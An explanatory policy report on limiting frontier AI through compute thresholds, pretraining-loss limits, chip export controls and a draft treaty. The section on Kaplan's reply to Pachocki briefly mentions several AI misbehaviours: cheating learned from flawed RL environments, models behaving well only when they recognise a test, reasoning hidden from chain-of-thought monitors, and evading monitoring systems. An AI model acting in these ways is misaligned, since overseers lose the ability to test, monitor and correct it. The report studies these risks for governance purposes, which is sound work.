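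A limit of 100 billion parameters would ban Kimi K2.5 if it applied to total parameters, but the model would be far below the limit if it applied only to active ones. The total determines how much memory a model needs, and the active number determines how much arithmetic it does for each token. If a treaty limited only active parameters, a developer could keep increasing the total by adding experts. A limit on the total would still allow a model with 100 billion parameters that uses all of them on every token, and that model would do about three times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.5.

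Size is also a poor guide to capability, because a smaller model with better training can overtake a larger one. In 2024 the American AI company Anthropic said its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outperformed its previous top model, Claude 3 Opus, on several tests. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes a similar pattern at Google.

Developers can improve a small model by distillation, which means training it on the output of a stronger one. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but had not released it. According to this report, which Understanding AI quotes, Anthropic used Opus to write training data for the smaller Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer small models. It charged $75 per million tokens of output from Claude 3 Opus and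 $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A parameter limit that applied only to released models would not prevent this method, because the developer could keep the large model inside the company. A limit on all models would cover the large one too, but inspectors would then have to look for unreleased models.

### Training compute

Training compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Engineers estimate it for pretraining with a simple formula:

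Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses only active parameters, because the others are not used for that token.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on roughly 30 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistakenly using the total number of parameters instead of the 32 billion active ones would give 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 31 times as much.

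A developer can spend the same amount of compute on very different models. Each row of this table uses 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations to produce one token after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 167 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| 400 billion | 42 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 2 trillion |
| 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 4 trillion |

These models would not be equally capable. A developer might not find enough good text to train the smallest, and the largest would be trained on little text for its size. But the smallest would cost about a twentieth as much to run as the largest, so a developer planning to run many copies might accept some loss of quality.

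The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which can make a large difference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before.

### Compute thresholds in law

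The laws that use training compute set thresholds, not ceilings. None of them stops a developer from training a larger model.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
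| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

In California and New York, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", though the developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category.

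The laws also define which computation counts toward the total. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The preamble to the EU act includes computation used to generate artificial training data, which would count part of the computation used in distillation. The preamble does not mention the computation used to train the larger model that produced the data.

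On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some had used far less compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. He also warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss some powerful models.

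Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The change would bring more Claude models under the rules, which makes the recommendation more credible than one that burdened only competitors.

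The disclosure matters for proposals to enforce a worldwide ban on large training runs, because small runs are harder to find. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0.

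Nesov also revised an estimate for the company's Opus 4 models, from 650 billion active parameters with 120 training tokens per parameter to 450 billion with 60 tokens per parameter. By the formula above, this lowers the estimated training compute from about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 7 × 10²⁵, from well above the American thresholds to below them. A regulator relying on outside estimates could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

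### How a fixed compute limit loosens

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year as developers find better methods. The paper combines models' scores on many tests with data on their training compute to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

If that rate continued, the requirement would fall like this:

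Compute needed after *t* years = original compute ÷ 6ᵗ

The last column is based on a hypothetical treaty ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. It shows how much compute a developer would have needed, using the methods available when the treaty took effect, to match the best model it could now train under the ceiling.

| Years since the ceiling took effect | Compute needed for what first took 10²⁶ | What the ceiling allows, in original compute |
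|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

After two years, the same ceiling would permit a model that would have taken 36 times as much compute at the start. Lowering the ceiling from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about 15 months of progress. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the ceiling by five-sixths every year. By the third year the ceiling would be less than a tenth of the compute that Kimi K2.5 needed for pretraining, so the rule would affect many developers who are far from the frontier today.

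The sixfold rate describes past progress, and future progress could be faster or slower. Epoch AI notes that some people expect much faster progress if AI systems fully automate AI research. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on training methods, even if training runs hardly grow.

However, a limit that slowed the leading companies would leave others with less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Their methods include distillation and adopting efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, so they need not find out for themselves what works. Progress might therefore be slower under a limit than during a race, though nobody has measured by how much.

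### What pretraining loss measures

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid part of this problem, because loss measures the result of pretraining instead of the effort that went into it. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, the loss falls and the model reaches the limit sooner.

To measure loss, a developer gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

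Loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

Perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent on one prediction and 25 percent on the next, its loss is the average of 0.69 and 1.39, or 1.04. A lower loss means better predictions. Developers also call the loss log-perplexity. The model's perplexity here is about 2.8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

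In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its internal software. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, linked several of these losses to abilities that appeared at about the same time. The perplexities in the table follow from the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
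| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | 2.0 | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently been falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

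Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the change in slope may come from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in the newsletter thezvi, doubts that explanation but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

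Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Unlike New START's ceilings, these limits would rise in steps as safety methods improved.

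He prefers loss to ordinary tests partly because researchers can keep measuring it after models have mastered the tests. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests used for GPT-3. He also worries that AI could discover many improvements to pretraining in a short time, conceivably as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

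Pachocki's evidence suggests that lower loss makes models more capable, but doesn't prove it. Mowshowitz points out that almost everything about these models improves over time, so a new ability that appears alongside a lower loss may have another cause. Pachocki also says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Negotiators could therefore set a limit at a loss of 0.70 without knowing what a model at that level would be able to do.

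OpenAI concedes four drawbacks in its post. One is that scores are hard to compare between companies, which use different test texts and training data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.9 per token and its tokens average four characters, while another has a loss of 1.0 per token and its tokens average five. The second model is the better predictor because its loss per character is lower (0.20 against 0.225).

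Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models' losses if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokens, so the figures are directly comparable. For companies that use different tokens, thezvi reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text. Those companies would still need a shared test text.

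Another drawback is that loss does not correspond to any task people care about, so a regulator could not infer from it whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network. Pachocki accepts this because he wants the measure to give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Loss also has an unknown floor above zero, since no model can predict text perfectly. Reducing loss from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but a third if it were 0.50. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would then allow bigger and bigger jumps in capability.

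The most serious concession is that loss does not reflect advances made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which has greatly increased what models can do without lowering their loss.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included his objections and the company's own loss curve. Readers can compare the shape of the two companies' curves but not their height, because each company uses its own data and units.

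To compare loss with capability, Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index combines many tests into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Anthropic's version adds many tests of its own, so its scores do not match the public ones, as the online notes *Epoch AI* explain. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

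| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5's better pretraining raised the score by only ten points over GPT-4o. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

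*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A ceiling needs an upper bound, so this is a strong objection to using loss alone. But the figures come from 2024 and 2025 models, when OpenAI's progress came mostly from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since then, and loss may track the capability of its 2026 models more closely.

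Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the score. They now try to make loss as low as possible, but under a limit they would benefit from a higher loss, and he thinks they could produce one very easily without making the model weaker. Pachocki's argument that perplexity has proved reliable over time is a weak reply, because that experience comes from teams that were trying to lower it. START I's 40 percent rule dealt with a similar incentive to test large missiles with few warheads.

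Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. Companies would spend their compute wherever the rule allowed. The resulting models could be just as capable but less safe. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed task can reward a model for cheating, and the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

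Some of Anthropic's test results suggest that more pretraining does not itself make models behave worse. Its automated score for misaligned behavior (behavior that departs from what people intend) falls as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But as Kaplan acknowledges, larger models may also be better at recognizing a test and behaving well during it.

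He also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. This supports Pachocki's proposal by giving a safety reason to limit pretraining, even if companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning.

### Measuring the finished model

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss:

- the model's general capability after all its training, using a measure such as the Epoch index
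- its ability to evade systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

A capability score for the finished model would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, whichever stage of training produced the gain. Both companies worry about losing control of a model they cannot monitor, and the test of evasion comes closest to measuring that danger. Kaplan thinks these measures could work with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to delay the use of new models in AI research.

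A developer can measure loss during pretraining, and Kaplan agrees that it helps forecast how strong the model will be. The developer can get a capability score for the finished model only after training it. The tests behind that score also need regular replacement, as Pachocki pointed out, and a company under a limit would have a reason to make its model look weak on them. Loss would therefore be more useful as an early warning, and tests of the finished model would determine whether a company had crossed the limit.

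Governments could instead limit all the compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of such work in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* A company could not escape this limit by moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, since both would count. It might try to relabel the work as safety research or product development, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would also discourage safety research. Even this broader limit would restrict progress less as methods became more efficient.

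All of these limits require information that companies normally keep secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, and McCandlish said disclosing Anthropic's training compute had a similar drawback. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to check measurements on unreleased models. Anthropic plans to give such evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As with nuclear inspections, a company may accept auditors more readily if they can confirm a number without revealing how the company achieved it.

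## Limits on AI chips and computing clusters

Outsiders usually have to rely on an AI company to report the training compute or loss of its models, but they can in principle count chips themselves. Many proposals therefore limit hardware instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and the data centers that house them are too large to hide from satellites.

Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. These facts come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An inspector could therefore record most new chips as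 they left a few factories.

Chips differ in speed, so a limit needs a common unit. American export rules use total processing performance:

Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,824. A chip with half that score counts as half an H100-equivalent.

### What nuclear inspections suggest about AI

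Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well governments had detected violations of nuclear agreements. The strongest inspection systems had no known major failures, although few countries had tested them by attempting a serious violation. (Baker wrote before the State Department concluded that Russia had probably exceeded New START's limits. By then inspections had stopped.)

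The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programs do not supply weapons. Its original, weaker inspection system concentrated on sites that countries had declared, and it missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. But Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under these inspections. This suggests that governments would find it easier to monitor declared data centers than to rule out hidden ones.

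Baker concluded that verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as verifying nuclear agreements, if governments prepared for it. They would need to develop ways to check how a chip is used without exposing its owner's secrets. They should also start with a limited inspection system that they could expand, much as the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

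The comparison works best for very large data centers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The chips are more like warheads than silos because they fit in a truck. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

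Civilian use makes inspections harder to negotiate. Most AI chips belong to companies, so nuclear power is a closer precedent than missiles. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that IAEA inspections would put their power industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-armed countries eased this fear by accepting inspections of their own commercial plants. Companies also worried about industrial espionage, though Baker cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of inspection data. AI companies have more to lose from a leak, because a thief who copied a model's parameters could run the model without repeating its training.

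The comparison between nuclear limits and AI limits is weakest on how fast the technology changes. The United States first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and still uses it, so a rule written for that missile could remain useful for decades. AI chips typically last only a few years, and better training methods keep increasing what a developer can do with each chip. The United States has issued new rules on chip exports every year since 2022.

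### How Nvidia redesigned chips to meet export limits

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule limited the performance of individual chips and set no ceiling on how many a Chinese company could own. A seller needed a license only if a chip met both of these conditions:

- a total processing performance of at least 4,800
- the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more

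The license requirement applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing just the chip-to-chip bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. It designed the A800 and H800 for China as versions of its restricted A100 and H100 chips. The table also includes the later H20.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB per second) | Memory (GB) | Performance density |
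|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 80 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 80 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 80 | 19.4 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 80 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 | 2.9 |

The A800 had a third less bandwidth than the A100, and the H800 had less than half the bandwidth of the H100, but both matched the original chips' processing performance. This reconfiguration was lawful, as it was when the Soviet Union fitted the larger SS-19 missile into slightly enlarged silos under SALT I.

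Lower bandwidth matters most when thousands of chips train one model, because they have to keep exchanging results and may sit idle while they wait. Engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and V3 was among the strongest freely downloadable models when it came out in December 2024.

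In October 2023 the United States revised the rule to cover chips designed to fall just below the old thresholds. It dropped the bandwidth test, so a processing performance of 4,800 was enough to require a license. That threshold was still in the regulations in 2025, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The revision also added a test of performance density:

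Performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimeters

A chip with a processing performance of only 1,600 now needed a license if its performance density was 5.92 or higher. Without this test, a buyer could have matched a large restricted chip by combining several small, efficient ones. The new rules covered the A800 and the H800.

A seller had to notify the US government or obtain a license before exporting somewhat weaker chips to China. This lower tier covered chips with a processing performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 fell just short of both combinations, with a performance of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

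The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, so a buyer would need about seven to match one H100. But the rule no longer limited bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full bandwidth, along with more and faster memory. The H20 was therefore much worse than the H800 for training but still useful for running finished models, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

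In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). H20 sales continued until the Trump administration halted them in April 2025. The administration allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

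The redesigns show that Nvidia could respond to each threshold by reducing what the rule measured while keeping most of the chip's other capabilities. But the 2023 revision forced Nvidia to cut the H100's processing performance by 85 percent to make the H20, whereas it had made the H800 without cutting any.

### Licensed chips and rented chips

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 matches the H100's processing performance, which is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and has considerably more memory. Officials had presumed they would refuse licenses for such chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced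 Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report on data released by a House committee. Licenses can therefore allow large exports above a threshold that remains in the regulations, although the approvals do not show how many chips arrived. Tightening the policy later would not recover chips already delivered, because export controls limit only new supplies.

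Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not clearly cover the sale of computing time. Data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became major importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Chinese developer could train a model on the chips there without increasing the number of chips in China.

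On November 19, 2026, the United States restricted this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million in total processing performance to companies based in China or certain other restricted countries. That equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824).

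The rule adds up the performance of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit just by splitting one service among several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the government should add up performance across their sites. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

*United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, notes that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. Data centers that already provide access above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. US officials say the 2023 rule already prohibited these services, but lawyers at Morrison Foerster and the National Law Review question this reading.

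The November rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. It formally rescinds most of the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration adopted in January 2025. That system never took full effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

### A draft treaty to limit AI training

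Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until they can prevent it from causing human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto decisions by its technical body. The draft limits both training and the hardware that could support secret training:

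| Limit | What it applies to | Gap it is meant to close |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run above this is illegal | Training a more capable model from the beginning |
| 10²³ FLOP | Any post-training run above this is illegal | Greatly improving a model that already exists |
| 10²² FLOP | Runs above this need approval and monitoring | Using medium-sized runs to develop better training methods |
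| 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory | Larger clusters must be registered and monitored | Training on chips that inspectors do not know about |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they chose a cautious ceiling.

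Post-training is further training of a model after pretraining. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Some of these models are free to download, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop anyone from making them much stronger. The draft treats all further training of these older models as post-training, so a developer could not avoid the lower limit by calling the training something else.

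For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The inspectors could also see whether developers were getting better results from the same amount of computation, which would be a reason to lower the limits.

The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would then take 7.3 days to complete a small run of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Few individuals would have to register, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

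Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and move them to declared sites. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, much as START I counted a silo as full until its owner destroyed it.

Like any fixed compute limit, these would restrict AI capabilities less as training methods improved. If training efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, training a model as capable as V3 would take 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, exactly the ceiling. At Epoch AI's later sixfold rate, it would take 5 × 10²³.

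The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. The research restrictions are the draft's weakest part, because a researcher can develop an idea without a large cluster and satellites can't detect that work. If the restrictions failed, governments would have to keep lowering the hardware limits until they covered ordinary computers.

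### Breakout under the draft treaty

The draft would let countries keep their chips to run existing models under supervision. A country that left the agreement could start using them for training again. Its breakout time would depend on how many it had:

Breakout time = preparation time + (training compute ÷ computation per day)

The table uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed and leaves out preparation, such as reconnecting the chips and assembling training data.

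| H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A country with one very large data center could pass the training ceiling in an afternoon once it was ready, whereas uploading warheads to submarines would take months. However, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not necessarily produce a dangerous model, and nobody knows how much training it would take to produce one.

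Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a country a decade or more. But people would also lose the benefits of existing AI, so their draft relies on tracking chips and enforcing the rules instead. It allows limits on annual chip production to prevent stockpiling but does not propose a number.

Concentrating chips at declared sites would also make them easier for other countries to disable. Those countries would have only days to respond to a violation, so sanctions would probably come too late, and the agreement would depend on governments being willing to shut down or attack the violator's data centers. The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

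### Monitoring chips and finding hidden ones

Inspectors would have to check what registered chips were doing as well as look for unregistered ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six possible sources of evidence:

- security features built into chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
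- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence agencies

They think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, so a violator would have to defeat several at once. The methods that rely on people are available now, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. The technical methods need much more development before they could stop a determined government from cheating.

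A data center's operator would declare each computing job, and inspectors would repeat parts of some jobs on secure chips to check the declarations. They would then add up the computation in all the declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate based on readings from the site's power sensors. A large difference could mean that the chips had done undeclared work.

This comparison would have to be very precise. Under the same assumptions about speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. A 1 percent error would be 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than enough for a run that would need approval under the draft. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1 percent error would be 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the ceiling on training. Power accounting could therefore support other checks at large sites but could not replace them.

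Unregistered clusters create a different problem. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that developers could exceed such training thresholds by spreading the work over smaller clusters, at added cost. Rahman, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends several countermeasures and rates how well they would work:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments |
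|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Registration threshold for memory | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |

The draft agreement now limits a cluster's memory as well as its processing speed, because speed alone does not show how large a model the cluster can hold. Rahman proposed the memory limit of 1,280 GB, equal to the memory of 16 H100s, and estimates that it would raise the cost of one prohibited model by about half. The limit would also force a violator to operate more sites, giving inspectors more chances to find one.

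More sites also need more staff, any of whom might report the violation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips, and the Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. These rewards are much less useful against a foreign government that can threaten its own employees. Financial investigators could also look for unexplained chip purchases, as they already look for bank deposits split up to avoid reporting rules.

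A registry would be more reliable if inspectors could confirm each chip's location remotely. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Older chips without the necessary features would still need physical inspections.

Nvidia has built software that locates AI chips but has opposed legislation that would require location checks. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use the software, according to the Ecuadorian broadcaster Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026). The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, about a ninth of the number of chips that the United States approved for Chinese companies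 in the six months to May.

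## Limits on inference capacity and running copies

A developer could obey every limit on training and still run its finished model on all the chips it owns or can rent. A ceiling on inference could apply to the number of running copies of the model (instances), the tokens they produce, or the chips they run on.

None of the best-known laws and proposals caps the number of copies of a model that can run at once. The laws in the EU, California and New York set their thresholds on training compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training runs and makes owners register clusters, but lets countries keep running existing models under supervision. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for rules on models, data and code, such as a rule that developers must test a model before deploying it widely. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*,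 a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which is a limit on capability. The American export rule of November 2026 comes closer to a cap on copies because it limits how much processing performance Chinese companies can rent without a license, but it does not count the copies they run.

### Why the number of copies means little

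Suppose a company's data centers produce one million tokens a second by running 10,000 copies of a model at 100 tokens a second each. If a treaty capped the company at 1,000 copies, it could comply without losing any output, as long as its hardware could run each copy at 1,000 tokens a second.

The faster copies would even be better at work in which each step depends on the one before. If such a problem takes a million tokens of reasoning, a copy needs 2.8 hours at 100 tokens a second but only 17 minutes at 1,000. Speed helps less when the copy has to wait for something such as a laboratory experiment.

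Hardware limits how far a company can trade copies for speed. A chip first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast it can read its memory. Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation for Inference* and add that electricity, more than computing capacity, now limits the performance of large systems.

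Memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every new token. Suppose the parameters take up 32 GB and the chip reads 3,200 GB a second. It can read them 100 times a second, so no conversation can go faster than 100 tokens a second. But each reading can serve many conversations at once, so with 50 conversations the chip can produce 5,000 tokens a second in total.

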